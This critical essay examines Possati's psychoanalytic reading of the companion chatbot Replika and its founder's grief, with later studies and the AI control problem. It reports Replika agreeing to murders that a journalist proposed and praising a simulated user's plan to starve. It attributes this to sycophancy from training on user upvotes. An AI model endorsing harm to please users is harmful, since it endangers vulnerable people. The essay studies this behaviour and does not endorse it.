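# Luca M. Possati's "Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence: the case of Replika"

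## Replika and Possati's psychoanalytic approach before 2022

Replika is a companion chatbot: a conversational program that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. In *Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence* (2022), an article in the journal AI & Society, the philosopher Luca M. Possati uses it as the case study for a general thesis, that unconscious processes in human beings influence the design and behaviour of AI systems. The human being in question is mainly Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, who had lost her closest friend, and Possati looks for traces of her mourning in the app. (The article went online in January 2022 and belongs to the journal's 2023 volume, so citations give both years.)

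### A bot for a dead friend

Kuyda met Roman Mazurenko in 2008, when she was editing a Moscow magazine that covered the parties he threw. Most of the public record of their friendship comes from Casey Newton's *Speak, Memory* (2016), a long report in The Verge and Possati's main source for this history. Both became entrepreneurs. Kuyda founded the company Luka with Philip Dudchuk in 2013, according to Pediconi (2025), and its first product was a messenger app for chatbots, starting with one that booked restaurant tables. On 28 November 2015, a car struck Mazurenko as he crossed a street in Moscow, and he died in hospital. There was no grave to visit, and he had posted little on social media, but Kuyda still had thousands of his text messages, with the unusual spelling and personal phrasing of a man with dyslexia.

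The following February she asked her engineers to build a neural network in Russian, at first without telling them why. They trained it on more than 30 million lines of Russian text. Kuyda added hundreds of her own exchanges with Mazurenko, leaving out a few that seemed too personal, and ten friends and relatives, including his parents, contributed more than 8,000 lines. The engineers tuned the network to answer in Mazurenko's own words when one of his messages fitted and in generic Russian otherwise, so only a small share of the output was his. Luka later replaced this "selective" model with a "generative" one, which could recombine snippets of his texts into new sentences.

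Some details suggest that grief was not the technology's only source. Luka's staff had already, for fun, trained bots on the closed captions of the sitcom *Silicon Valley* to make them talk like its characters. Pediconi mentions another Luka bot, Marfa, to which Telegram users could talk about their hopes and fears. Mazurenko had spent part of his last summer on a proposal for "memorial forests", where trees would grow over biodegradable burial capsules, with a digital display at the foot of each tree. In *Chatting With the Dead*, Sisto writes that Kuyda took her inspiration from an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a young woman subscribes to a simulation of her dead fiancé, though Newton reports only that Kuyda saw it after Mazurenko's death and had mixed feelings.

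Kuyda announced the bot on Facebook on 24 May 2016. Anyone with the Luka app could write to it in Russian or English, including, according to Quartz, people who had never met Mazurenko. His friends disagreed about it. Four of them told Kuyda that the project disturbed them and refused to use it, and another complained publicly that she had rushed it and the result was half-baked. Mazurenko's mother was grateful and said she was getting to know her son better. His father, who has a technical education, said it was just a program and found its wrong answers hard to read.

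Kuyda was reassured by reading anonymised logs that several users shared with her. She found people telling the bot that they missed Mazurenko, or asking what he remembered. One man wrote to it repeatedly about a bad time at work. She concluded that people mainly used the bot as a listener. Newton's report does not prove that strangers will confide in a machine, because it does not distinguish friends from strangers among the hundreds of people who tried the bot. The man who wrote about work also told it "I wish you were here", which sounds like something a friend would write.

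By the autumn of 2016 Kuyda had lost interest in restaurant bots. The Mazurenko project had convinced her that a commercial chatbot must stir some emotion in its users, and she was steering Luka towards a new product, Replika. It was then a cross between a diary and a personal assistant. It would ask its users questions, learn to text as they did, perhaps one day negotiate with the cable company for them, and remain after they died. The first Replika was thus a Mazurenko bot that people would make of themselves in advance. The app that Possati analyses in 2022, which offers friendship and psychological help, came from a later idea, and any argument that traces its design to Kuyda's loss has to account for that change.

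On 21 July 2017, Quartz released a video, *The story of Replika, the AI app that becomes you*, which presents Replika's earliest version as a bot that turns into a digital representation of the user as the two interact. Possati links to the video in the notes to his 2022 article.

### Four terms

In psychoanalysis, the unconscious consists of wishes, memories and conflicts that influence a person without their awareness. For example, someone who dreads the dentist may keep forgetting the appointment and sincerely blame a bad memory. Possati insists on Freud's narrow sense of the term, which refers to repressed material, kept out of awareness because admitting it would hurt, rather than to all mental work that goes unnoticed, such as parsing a sentence. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021), Possati explains repression as a failure of translation. Freud pictured the mind as several memory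 systems, each of which rewrites what it receives from an earlier one. Repressed material never gets rewritten, so it remains under the earlier system's rules and returns as repetition.

Projection means attributing one's own feelings or wishes to someone or something else, as when a man who is angry with his wife believes that she is angry with him. In transference, a patient repeats towards the analyst feelings that first formed in earlier relationships. For example, a woman whose father often criticized her may take her analyst's every silence as criticism.

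In projective identification, a person places part of themselves in someone else and then experiences that other person as containing it. For example, a mother who cannot admit she is nervous about her son's exam fusses over him until he is too anxious to sleep, and then she calms him down. The term goes back to Melanie Klein, and Wilfred Bion used it to explain how infants survive their own distress. The baby pushes its fear into the mother, and a mother who can bear the fear returns it in a form the baby can bear too. Thomas Ogden, whom Possati follows closely, divides the process into three steps: a person fantasizes about putting something into another person, actually pressures that person to feel it, and takes the feeling back after the other has processed it.

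One of Ogden's cases shows how projective identification differs from plain projection. A patient, Mr K., kept calling his analysis worthless and paid his bills later and later. The analyst found himself letting sessions run over because he felt guilty about charging for them. On Ogden's reading, the patient could not acknowledge his own greed, because his mother had silently blamed it for his father's desertion, so the analyst came to feel it instead. The treatment progressed again once the analyst could tolerate the feeling. In plain projection, the other person does not have to take on the feeling or even be present.

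### AI as a mirror

Possati had applied psychoanalysis to AI two years before the Replika article. *Algorithmic unconscious* (2020) starts from the mirror stage, the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's account of how a child between six and eighteen months first gets a sense of self. At first the child takes its reflection for another child who copies its every movement, and it tries in vain to get round the mirror. Then it notices that the adult holding it and the objects nearby appear twice, once in the room and once in the reflection. One face appears only in the reflection, and the child works out that this face is its own. For Lacan, the discovery brings both pleasure and a kind of loss, because the child gets its unity from an image that is outside it and reversed.

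Possati rereads the scene using the actor-network theory of Bruno Latour, an anthropologist of science, which treats people and objects alike as actors that change one another. On this reading, the self emerges from the association of the child, the mirror, the adult and the things around them. Once the child has its self-image, it loses sight of the rest, much as people lose sight of the laboratory work behind a scientific fact once it is settled. Latour calls this closure a black box, and Possati adds that the unconscious is one. He considers the objection that the mirror is incidental and that a child really finds itself in its mother. He replies that before language the mother is one material object among many, but this is hard to reconcile with how differently infants treat faces and furniture.

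Possati also counts language as a technology. In Lacan's version of the Oedipus complex, a prohibition, which he associates with the father, blocks the child's wish to be one with its mother, and the blocked wish opens the way to language. Here an unconscious conflict gives rise to a technology, whereas in the mirror scene a technology helps to form the unconscious. For Possati, AI is the third "register", after the image and the word, in which human beings look for themselves. People build a machine meant to match their intelligence, watch whether its behaviour resembles theirs, and credit it with a mind if it does. The machine takes on human ways of speaking, and people begin to describe themselves as machines.

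In the 2020 article, "algorithmic unconscious" refers to the negotiations between human desire, logic and hardware that neither programmers nor users see. Possati proposes studying software errors as Freudian slips because he thinks these hidden tensions surface in them. This is the article's boldest and least supported claim. Philosophers of computing already sort errors into categories such as failed components, faulty interactions between hardware and software, and design mistakes, and an engineer who finds a failed component can fix the error by replacing it. Possati complains that such lists classify errors without explaining them, but he gives no example of an error that the psychoanalytic reading explains and the engineering one doesn't.

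### From identification to projective identification

The 2021 book keeps Latour's ideas and most of Lacan's, but its central concept is now projective identification, which Possati calls the unconscious root of AI. He distinguishes his approach from that of Sherry Turkle, who had studied since the 1980s how computers change people's sense of themselves and who compared the computer to an inkblot test. Turkle mainly analyses how projection affects people, while Possati asks how it affects the machine.

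Ogden's three steps apply to people and machines roughly as follows. First, people split off an ability or a feeling, because it frightens them or because they want to protect it, and assign it to a machine. Second, they press the machine to simulate it. Third, they start to take it back in, which becomes possible because a better simulation helps them see the ability or feeling more clearly as outside themselves. An amulet can't play this part because it never responds, and neither can a refrigerator, because people don't ask it to be like them. Possati uses Donald Winnicott's idea of the transitional object, such as a blanket or teddy bear that helps a small child bear its mother's absence, to explain how an object could stand in for a mother.

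He calls the process "emotional programming" and holds that it comes before ordinary programming. The book gives two answers to how this process affects software, and they do not fit together well. The more modest answer is that emotion never enters the code but can influence how people conceive and write it. Programmers have to decide what the problem is, which language to use, what data to feed in and how to interpret the output, and their unacknowledged wishes could influence any of these decisions. That seems plausible, and researchers could check it by observing teams of programmers, as the book recommends.

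Possati gives the other answer at the end of the same chapter. He describes projective identification as a flow of data that cannot be reduced to strings of numbers and that affects the machine as any other data flow does. He writes that a person's unconscious "continues to live in the machine", and adds that this is not a metaphor. It is hard to see how that claim could be literally true, because a program's behaviour depends on its code, inputs and hardware, and Possati has just conceded that emotion does not pass into the code.

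Neither answer gives the machine a mind of its own. The 2020 article declines to attribute consciousness, feelings or moods to machines. On whether simulating a mind differs from having one, the book's answer is "I do not know", and Possati confines himself to behaviour. Intelligence, in his usage, belongs to the dealings between people and machines: people interpret what a system does, within the limits of logic and hardware, and call it intelligent when it collaborates with them usefully. He does muddy this by allowing projective identification to run from machines to humans and even from machine to machine. What travels in those cases, though, is content that came from people in the first place. His example is algorithmic bias, where a system picks up a prejudice from human data and passes it on, and there the statistics of the data seem to explain the result without any help from Bion.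 (Possati's later book *Unconscious Networks* (2023), whose fourth chapter returns to Replika, goes further and spreads mind itself across brains, bodies and artefacts.)

Possati's argument depends on psychoanalysis, and he writes that if a reader rejects that background, "the discussion ends immediately". Marc Cheong's 2024 book review in the same journal, AI & Society, cites one of the fullest recent statements of the long-standing case against Freud, Frederick Crews's *Freud: The Making of an Illusion*. Possati acknowledges the critics but replies that the basic assertions of psychoanalytic theory remain valid. He also appeals to cognitive science, which he believes has conclusively demonstrated that the unconscious exists. But much of that evidence concerns automatic processing that nobody needs to repress, and Possati himself insists that this is not what Freud meant by the unconscious.

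*Beyond the black box* (2025) uses psychoanalytic theory to object to the slogan that algorithms are the new unconscious. It draws on Ignacio Matte-Blanco, a Chilean analyst who held that unconscious thought ignores distinctions on which ordinary logic depends, such as the one between a part and the whole. Algorithms rely on those distinctions, so an algorithm would be a poor model of the unconscious. This objection applies more to the title of Possati's book than to its modest thesis, which locates the unconscious in people and looks for its effects in what they build. It does count against the stronger claim that somebody's unconscious could live on in the software.

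## The 2022 argument: how a founder's grief is said to shape a chatbot

Possati's article went online on 7 January 2022 and was published in AI & Society 38(4), pages 1725–1738, in 2023. The abstract only outlines the argument, so this section takes the details of each step from chapter 4 of Possati's Routledge book *Unconscious Networks*. According to a note in the book, the chapter develops the article. It relies mainly on works by Pierre Bourdieu, Sigmund Freud and Mark Fisher that are also in the article's bibliography.

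### A chatbot that approved of murder

On 30 September 2020, when about seven million people were using Replika, the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera published an article by a journalist who had set out to trick it. As Possati retells the conversation, the journalist told Replika about someone who hated artificial intelligence, mentioned a chance to hurt this person, and asked for advice. Replika answered, "To eliminate it." The journalist asked whether that meant killing him, and the app replied, "Correct." It also agreed when the journalist proposed killing the man to save Replika. The journalist reported getting its approval for two more killings, including that of its own programmer, and Replika expressed gratitude and no shock.

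Possati calls this behaviour a symptom and tries to explain it in the chapter. But most of the content came from the journalist, whose questions introduced the hatred, the opportunity, the killing and the motive of saving Replika. Replika contributed the word "eliminate" and a series of yeses. The Corriere nevertheless presented the app as having convinced a journalist to kill three people, while Possati writes that the journalist convinced the app. He also writes that Replika suggests suicide, but the dialogue in the chapter is only about murder. The chapter first mentions suicide as a worry about what the app might have told a suicidal user.

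He concludes that Replika broke all three of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under these rules from science fiction, a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, with each rule giving way to the ones before it. This hardly sets Replika apart from other AI systems. In the introduction to the same book, Possati cites the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's view that nobody can translate these laws into an AI system.

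### The data, the machine or something between

One explanation is that Replika repeats what people put into its data. By Possati's account, Luka trained it on 50 million conversations from Twitter, and people who write there sometimes want each other dead. Another is that the data are neutral and the machine is at fault, because a better machine would filter out such tendencies and distinguish murder from other actions. Possati prefers to look for the cause between the data and the machine. He calls this the most complex option because it requires analysing the whole situation.

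Possati supports the choice with an argument from the study of machine behaviour, a field that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues outlined in 2019. Its researchers observe AI systems much as biologists observe animals. Even someone who knows a program's code cannot predict what it will do in every setting without running it, so an account of the mechanism alone will be incomplete. Replika also adapts to each user. Possati describes it as the set of all the millions of Replikas, and two of them may behave in opposite ways in the same situation.

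These are good reasons to study Replika in use. But company restrictions kept Possati from analysing the source code and users' conversations. He therefore examines only the relationship between Replika and its creators, through the way they tell the story of its origin. He follows the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and Wessel Reijers, who hold that people make sense of technologies through narrative, and he correctly points out that statistics cannot show who designed a system or why. But his account of the "whole situation" now covers only the founder. It leaves out the journalist who laid the trap, the data and the machine, although he hasn't shown that either the data or the machine is insufficient to explain the dialogue.

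From there, the argument runs as follows:

1. Replika approved of killing when a journalist led it to. This is an observation, from one newspaper article about one person's conversations.
2. Kuyda built a bot from a dead friend's messages, saw people confide in it, and went on to build Replika. This is also an observation, from press reports and Kuyda's own account.
3. An AI system is a social agent that absorbs unconscious dispositions from the people and the setting that produce it. This is a theoretical premise, adapted from Bourdieu.
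4. Kuyda did not complete her mourning, because the software took her friend's place. This is an interpretation of her state of mind, and Possati presents it as a hypothesis.
5. The unfinished mourning influenced Replika's design and goes on acting in the software, outside anybody's mind. This is an interpretation too, and it makes a causal claim.
6. The avatar's appearance and the approval of killing are traces of that mourning. Anyone could observe the appearance and the approval, but calling them traces is an interpretation.

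### Habitus in software

Bourdieu, a French sociologist, pictured society as a set of fields, such as art, religion, the market and the university. People hold positions in a field and compete for its capital, which includes resources such as money and prestige. They learn how to behave there from family, school and work, mostly without being told any rules. Bourdieu called the dispositions they acquire this way habitus. For example, a professor's daughter may arrive at university already knowing how to interrupt a lecturer politely, and her classmates may take this for natural confidence. Bourdieu held that habitus becomes part of the body and that new experience keeps revising it.

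He also called it a form of the unconscious, because people forget the history that gave them their habits. This forgetting differs from repression, which Possati elsewhere treats as essential to Freud's concept. The professor's daughter learned to interrupt without noticing that she was learning, and she has no painful lesson to repress.

Scholars who had already applied Bourdieu to technology disagreed about whether it was part of habitus, a field, or a form of capital. Possati reviews this debate and goes further, treating technology as a social agent with its own habitus. He argues that for Bourdieu, an agent is a body that occupies a position in a field and is marked by the field's power relations, and that it need not be a conscious subject. Designed objects also come out of a field, and designing them passes on the field's dispositions as upbringing does to a child. Software could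 therefore have a habitus without experiencing anything. Possati's example is an AI system that discriminates against women, which on this view has absorbed the habit from the people and institutions around it.

That is a reasonable way to describe biased software. It works less well for Kuyda's grief, because habitus belongs to groups. Habitus could explain how San Francisco's start-up world influenced Replika, and Possati says he will analyse the social context in which the app was born, but he then tells the story of one friendship and one death. Bourdieu partly connects habitus to individual psychology in a passage Possati quotes, which lists projection, identification and transference among the processes through which people acquire their dispositions. But that passage is about how a social setting shapes a person. Possati needs to explain how one person's private grief shaped a product,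 and for that he turns to Freud.

### Mourning in a loop

In *Mourning and Melancholia* (1917), Freud described mourning as normal but slow work. The mourner sees that the loved person is gone and has to withdraw all libido, Freud's word for the energy of desire and attachment, from that person. People resist this even when someone new is available. They give way one memory or expectation at a time, and meanwhile the dead person goes on existing in their minds. For example, a widower may accept at the funeral that his wife is dead and still have to learn it again the first time he cooks for one. Possati divides the process into three phases. The mourner loses someone, resists letting go, and then overcomes that resistance and can form a new attachment.

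Melancholia can begin with the same loss, but the melancholic often cannot say what they have lost. The libido turns back to the self instead of moving on to someone else. One part of the self then identifies with the lost person and another part judges it, so the melancholic, unlike the mourner, feels worthless. For example, a man whose wife has left him may call himself cold and unreliable when he is really angry with her for being so.

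Possati relies on a remark Freud made about mourning, rather than diagnosing Kuyda with melancholia. Freud wrote that a mourner can resist letting go so strongly that they turn away from reality and cling to the dead person through a "hallucinatory wishful psychosis", in which they seem to perceive what they wish for. He compared this state to dreaming and thought it happens only when the mind also stops testing its perceptions against reality. He added that mourners normally come to accept reality.

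Possati hypothesizes that something like this hallucination took the form of software. In his account, Kuyda's libido returned to Mazurenko instead of moving on to a new attachment. It did so through a technology that gave the illusion of fresh contact with him, so she repeated her mourning instead of completing it. He describes the software as "a replica of the lost object" and compares the algorithm's role to that of a dream. He also thinks that this resistance gave the algorithm its structure and thereby influences how users relate to Replika.

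Some of the record fits Possati's argument. Possati quotes Newton's report that Kuyda had wanted one more chance to speak with Mazurenko and that the project sometimes gave her nightmares. But Possati also quotes Newton's statement that she had begun to feel at peace about Mazurenko's death, partly because she had built a place to direct her grief. She compared writing to the bot to putting a message in a bottle, and cared more about sending it than about any reply. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) quotes her saying in 2016 that the point was to accept the death and not stay in denial. Judging by these remarks, she doesn't seem to have stopped testing her perceptions against reality.

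A psychoanalyst could fairly answer that people in denial seldom know it, so Kuyda's statement that she has accepted the death proves little. But then it is unclear what could count against Possati's hypothesis, because his evidence about her state of mind consists of journalism and her public statements.

The hypothesis also fits the Mazurenko bot much better than it fits Replika. The memorial bot stood in for a particular dead man, while Replika was, in Quartz's words, "a blank slate" that each user filled in. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* repeats an allegation that the memorial bot's code became the foundation for Replika, which would give the two a direct technical link. But shared code could pass on a method of producing sentences without passing on anyone's grief. And by Possati's own account, Kuyda moved on to Replika because she saw strangers confide in the first bot, which explains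 her decision without a theory of mourning.

Possati cites research on the social side of algorithms to show that the hypothesis is plausible. Angèle Christin found that web journalists and legal professionals interpret the same algorithms very differently, and Lucas Introna argues that each action of an algorithm inherits something from the actors before it. This work supports the claim that software has a social history, but the claim that a founder's unfinished mourning is part of that history needs much more evidence.

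### Fisher and the unconscious outside the mind

Possati takes his last piece of theory from Fisher, a British cultural critic, borrowing two ideas that suit a chatbot that writes like a dead man. The first is the eerie, which Fisher connects in *The Weird and the Eerie* (2016) with finding something where there should be nothing, or nothing where there should be something. A ship that drifts past with dinner on the tables and nobody aboard is eerie because people wonder who or what has been at work there. The second is hauntology, Jacques Derrida's term, which Fisher uses for the way something absent, such as a vanished past or a future that never came, still affects the present.

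Possati uses Fisher's political writing to bring in the unconscious. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), Fisher argued that most people can no longer imagine an alternative to capitalism, that work now consists largely of communicating, and that it follows people into their dreams. In Possati's reading, Fisher shows that digital technology has turned the unconscious into an alien force outside the mind. Possati calls this the de-psychologization, or de-humanization, of the unconscious, and sees it in Replika. In his account, Kuyda projected her mourning into an algorithm, and her drives then became "autonomous and active" and went on acting outside her. He thinks machine learning contributes to this because the app absorbs what designers and users project onto it and evolves on that basis.

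Fisher, though, describes how the economy shapes people's wishes, which offers little support for Possati's argument that one woman's wishes became part of a product. The more modest view in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, that feelings affect software only through people's decisions about it, would be easier to accept. If Kuyda made Replika patient and always available because she missed her friend, it would stay that way after she stopped grieving. But in the 2022 paper, Possati claims that the drives themselves are still active.

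Possati may also be mistaken about Fisher. He treats the eerie as a form of Freud's *unheimlich*, or the uncanny, the unease people feel when something familiar they have repressed returns in a strange form. Fisher's introduction is subtitled "Beyond the Unheimlich", and according to the blog Torpedo the Ark, he regarded equating the two as a retreat from what lies outside us. Another blog, Xenogothic (2023), describes the book as an elaboration of Freud's theory, which is closer to Possati's view. The distinction affects whether Kuyda's biography could help explain Replika, because something uncanny leads back to somebody's repressed past, while something eerie need not lead back to anybody.

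### The avatar and the bug

Possati sees traces of the mourning in Replika's avatar. He describes a figure dressed completely in black in an otherwise empty white room. Its expression doesn't change, and its body is rigid and "almost lifeless". To him, it seems suspended in an imaginary reality beyond the human world.

VICE's *The People in Intimate Relationships With AI Chatbots* describes a different avatar, Lal, whose user in Texas treats her like one of his children. Lal has carrot-coloured hair and also wears a black shirt, but with skinny jeans and Converse shoes. She avoids eye contact and shuffles nervously, so VICE's writer saw somebody shy where Possati saw something close to a corpse. One would also expect an empty room and a stiff body from a small company with a limited animation budget.

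Possati himself had many conversations with Replika. He also tried free association, the psychoanalytic technique in which a patient says whatever comes to mind, using a mode in which the app answered with short phrases and animated images. He noticed looping clichés, credible and sometimes creative stories, contradictions, hesitations and changes of subject. He does not link the clichés to the loop of mourning, probably rightly, since much the same list would fit most chatbots of the time.

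Possati insists that Replika's approval of murder is more than a technical error, but he interprets it in several ways that do not fit together. He first treats it as a sign that Replika has taken on unconscious tendencies from people, and asks why the app is so indifferent to death. Later he writes that the bug reveals that the algorithm cannot understand the human world because it is only a set of computations. This is close to the explanation he passed over at the start, that the machine isn't good enough. He also calls the bug a return of the repressed, but in this reading it is the users who repress. They overlook Replika's rigid conversation and scant empathy because they want to identify with it. Neither of these later readings involves Kuyda's grief.

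In the reading that does depend on the founder's grief, Possati does not explain how her refusal to let go of a dead friend would make software indifferent to death. Perhaps a bot that keeps a dead man talking makes death seem unimportant, but the theory would have fitted the opposite outcome too. A founder who could not bear one death might just as well have built a chatbot that expressed horror at killing.

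## Later tests of the explanation, and what it implies for controlling AI

Possati explains Replika's behaviour without having seen its source code or its users' conversations. At the end of his 2023 chapter, he says how he would have checked his hypotheses if the company had given him access to both. He would have searched the conversations for related words and themes, and read the code using critical code studies, a field that interprets programs as cultural texts.

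The chapter's contribution is mostly theoretical. Possati applies Latour's actor-network theory to Replika and treats it as a "collective" of Kuyda, Mazurenko, the users and the software, in which the software is as active as the people. He calls his method technoanalysis and describes it as a type of reverse engineering. The analyst takes the network apart, looks for points where it resists, and asks whether human drives lie behind the resistance. Possati calls these points anti-mediations, and he counts Replika's approval of murder as one because its makers designed the app to help people.

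The new term names the puzzle but doesn't solve it. Following the method strictly would also mean studying the engineers, the training data and the buttons users press, because they are as much a part of the network as Kuyda is.

### Trained to please

Some of that evidence is public. *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API и что из этого вышло* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API and what came of it"), a set of slides by Denis Fedorenko from 2021, explains how he and his colleagues at Replika built the model that wrote many of the chatbot's replies. In 2020, the company joined a trial of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI offered as an online service. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the engineers gave it the start of a transcript of a conversation between two people and let it write the next line. Fedorenko rated the replies excellent. But Replika had to pay for them and follow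 OpenAI's terms of use, and its engineers could not experiment on the model directly.

They replaced it with GPT-2, an older and smaller model that anyone could download, and trained it further on conversations from Twitter. They judged the result by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the replies in a set of test conversations, and by the share of its replies that users upvoted.

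Then they trained the model to get upvotes. The company had kept GPT-3's replies and users' reactions to them, so the engineers could train GPT-2 on the replies that people had liked. By their measure, the new model did better than OpenAI's. It produced ten candidate replies to each message, and the system had to handle 200 requests a second. Fedorenko closed by arguing that the company could now keep improving the model in line with users' requests, and so make them happier.

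This suggests a rival explanation for Replika's alarming answers that doesn't require anyone to have an unconscious wish. If a user asks a leading question, a reply that goes along with it will probably get more upvotes than one that objects, and the company then trains Replika on the agreeable reply. AI researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

The slides do not prove that this happened in the Corriere dialogue. The journalist's article appeared in September 2020, and the replies could have come from GPT-3, an earlier model or a script. *Replika-Effect* (Pediconi, Brunori and colleagues, 2025) puts the pre-programmed share of Replika's responses at 30%. Training on upvoted GPT-3 replies could start only once users had voted on some of them, and that may have been after the dialogue. But even without training on votes, a model that merely continues transcripts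 would tend to agree, because in most transcripts a speaker who has just said yes to one murder is likely to say yes to the next.

Possati's account could accommodate some of this. He writes that Replika is not a simple sponge but learns according to rules and purposes its designers set. Learning from upvotes was one of those rules, and perhaps Kuyda's wish for a patient listener made it attractive. But almost any company with a consumer app and an upvote button might have chosen the same rule. The scripted replies would be a better place to look for her mourning, since people presumably wrote them. A researcher with access to the scripts could count how often they mention absence or death and compare the count with that for another company's scripts.

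### The same pattern in Character.ai

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika much more systematically than the Corriere journalist had. They created nine simulated users. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist reviewed the character descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters, and a second AI component checked that each line suited the role. After some introductory conversation, the characters raised risky subjects in 25 scenarios, each limited to 15 turns.

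This produced 1,674 exchanges, and GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. (Its safety verdicts were 86.8% accurate on a sample of 250 exchanges that the researchers had also labelled by hand.) About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. Most of the harm came from the supportive replies rather than from hostile ones. When a character with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to help her stick to the plan "no matter what".

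In the scenario closest to the Corriere dialogue, where the incel character shared violent fantasies, 31.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, though this is based on a single character and only about 15 exchanges. Replika refused or set a boundary in 23 replies across the whole study, and 18 of those were to the same character.

Possati asks why Replika is so indifferent to death. If that indifference were built into the software, we would expect it to show most clearly when users talk about dying. But in later testing, none of Replika's replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, compared with 62.5% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios. This is weak evidence about the Replika of 2020, because Luka has since changed its models and may have added safeguards for talk of suicide. Still, an app that goes along with users except where someone has taught it not to would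 produce roughly these results.

Juneja and Lomidze then ran the same characters and scenarios on Character.ai, a rival companion app with no comparable bereavement in its origin story. Across 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. Harm was again most frequent when the app supported or mirrored a user already at risk.

If both apps have the problem, and it is worse in the one with no connection to a friend's death, grief is an unlikely explanation. A tendency to please users would account for the problem in both. Possati could reply that the two apps may behave alike for different reasons. That is possible, and the study did not examine how either company trained its models.

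### Was Kuyda's mourning unfinished?

Possati's explanation also depends on Freud's view that mourners have to let go of the dead. If Freud is right, a bot that lets someone keep talking to a dead friend looks like a way to avoid letting go.

Many grief researchers now disagree. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, draw on the theory of "continuing bonds", which Dennis Klass and colleagues set out in 1996. According to this theory, a bereaved person can keep a relationship with the dead while accepting the death, and may do better for it. For example, a widow might still ask herself what her husband would have said about the new neighbours, while knowing that he is dead.

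Krueger and Osler think a chatbot can help some people in this way. It can restore what they call habits of intimacy, such as talking over the day with someone whose way of speaking is familiar. Other philosophers worry that such a bot would replace the dead person, but Krueger and Osler answer that its limits are hard to miss, since it has no life of its own to talk about. They think users play a kind of make-believe, and they write that Kuyda "is not fooled" into thinking she is talking to Mazurenko.

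The difference between make-believe and hallucination matters for Possati's loop of mourning, which he bases on Freud's idea of a hallucination that satisfies a wish. Unlike people who hallucinate, people who play make-believe know that they are playing. If Kuyda was playing make-believe, her conversations with the bot are not a sign that her mourning had stalled. But Krueger and Osler had no better access to her state of mind than Possati did, since they too rely largely on Newton's report in The Verge. They also recommend such bots only for some people.

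Even writers who share Possati's psychoanalytic background have read the Replika case differently. In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) use Lacan's ideas to study "thanabots", or chatbots of the dead. They examined ten press reports about users and interviewed 15 people who imagined using one. They found that some users came to understand better what the dead person had meant to them, while others tried to keep the relationship exactly as it had been. Their example of the second group is Seakoo Wu, a Chinese father who used a digital copy of his dead son and hoped that technology would one day make people eternal.

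They put Kuyda in the first group, partly because she said the bot helped her answer questions about who Mazurenko was. They quote Possati's description of the loop as something that can happen to a user, not as a diagnosis of Kuyda. They also cite research Possati published in 2025, in which users of such bots reported seeing their relationship with the dead person more clearly. On their account, this clarity helped users process the loss.

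Two psychoanalytic readings of the same magazine report reach opposite conclusions about the same woman, and neither is based on an interview with her. Her remark about feeling at peace doesn't settle whether she had finished mourning, but Possati's explanation depends on her not having finished, and he has little evidence for that.

### What an interpretation can explain

Possati has a good reply to some of this. He says that a contextual interpretation and an account of the mechanism answer different questions. Upvotes may explain why Replika agreed with a user, but they do not explain why anybody wanted to build an artificial friend, or why that friend took the form it did.

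This defense works for the story of Replika's origin, since Kuyda's loss clearly belongs in any account of why the app exists. But Possati also asks why the bot suggests murder, which is a question about the bot's behavior. If he wants only to interpret the context, he should stop treating the approval of killing as a symptom of the founder's mourning. To explain the approval, he has to defend his account against those based on data and training.

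Psychoanalysts have raised more theoretical objections. *Beyond the black box* argues that algorithms follow a logic the unconscious ignores. This critique relies mainly on Matte-Blanco's claim that the unconscious treats every relation as if it held in both directions. If John is Peter's father, then for the unconscious Peter is also John's father.

The argument moves too quickly from how a program runs to what it can produce. A chatbot built entirely from ordinary logical operations can still write that Peter is his father's father, and Possati noticed Replika contradicting itself. The critique does accept the more modest half of his theory, that programmers' feelings influence what they build. It suggests, for instance, that a developer anxious about control might write an overly strict security algorithm.

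*The Digital Looking-Glass*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association in January 2026, makes a different criticism, that models like Possati's risk attributing human qualities to systems that have no body, childhood or feelings. This is a little unfair to Possati's earlier work, where he declined to attribute consciousness to machines, but it does apply to his claim that Kuyda's drives became "autonomous and active" in the software. The essay keeps the phrase "algorithmic unconscious" but uses it to mean the prejudices and associations that enter a system through its training data without anyone intending it. That meaning would fit a chatbot trained on Twitter, and it doesn't depend on the founder's biography.

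Other scholars have used Possati's work without adopting his diagnosis. Black and Johanssen, in *The Subject of AI*, group it with research by Magee and colleagues and others on what the "humanness" that developers program into AI reveals about their ideas of human beings. Replika is a good case because its makers advertised it as "the AI companion who cares" and trained it on users' approval. This suggests a rather narrow idea of caring, since people who care about someone sometimes have to tell them they are wrong.

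### The control problem

Possati wants the Replika case to help with the control problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want. (He also edited a book on the subject, *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence: Psychoanalysis and the Problem of Control* (2023).) He begins by criticizing what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of intelligence. Under this model, a person is intelligent if their actions are likely to achieve their goals, and a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve the goals people have set for it.

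Possati sees two dangers in it. The first comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine need not have decent goals. The second is Russell's own point that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. Possati gives the example of a robot that burns down a house after being asked to make sure it isn't burgled.

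Possati concludes that control is a problem of communication, and that the unconscious makes it harder, because people cannot tell a machine what they want if they are hiding it from themselves. He proposes analysing the wishes that people project onto AI systems and correcting those that could do harm. He had already described this kind of analysis as a form of "therapy" in his 2021 book. He also proposes designing better ways for people and machines to communicate.

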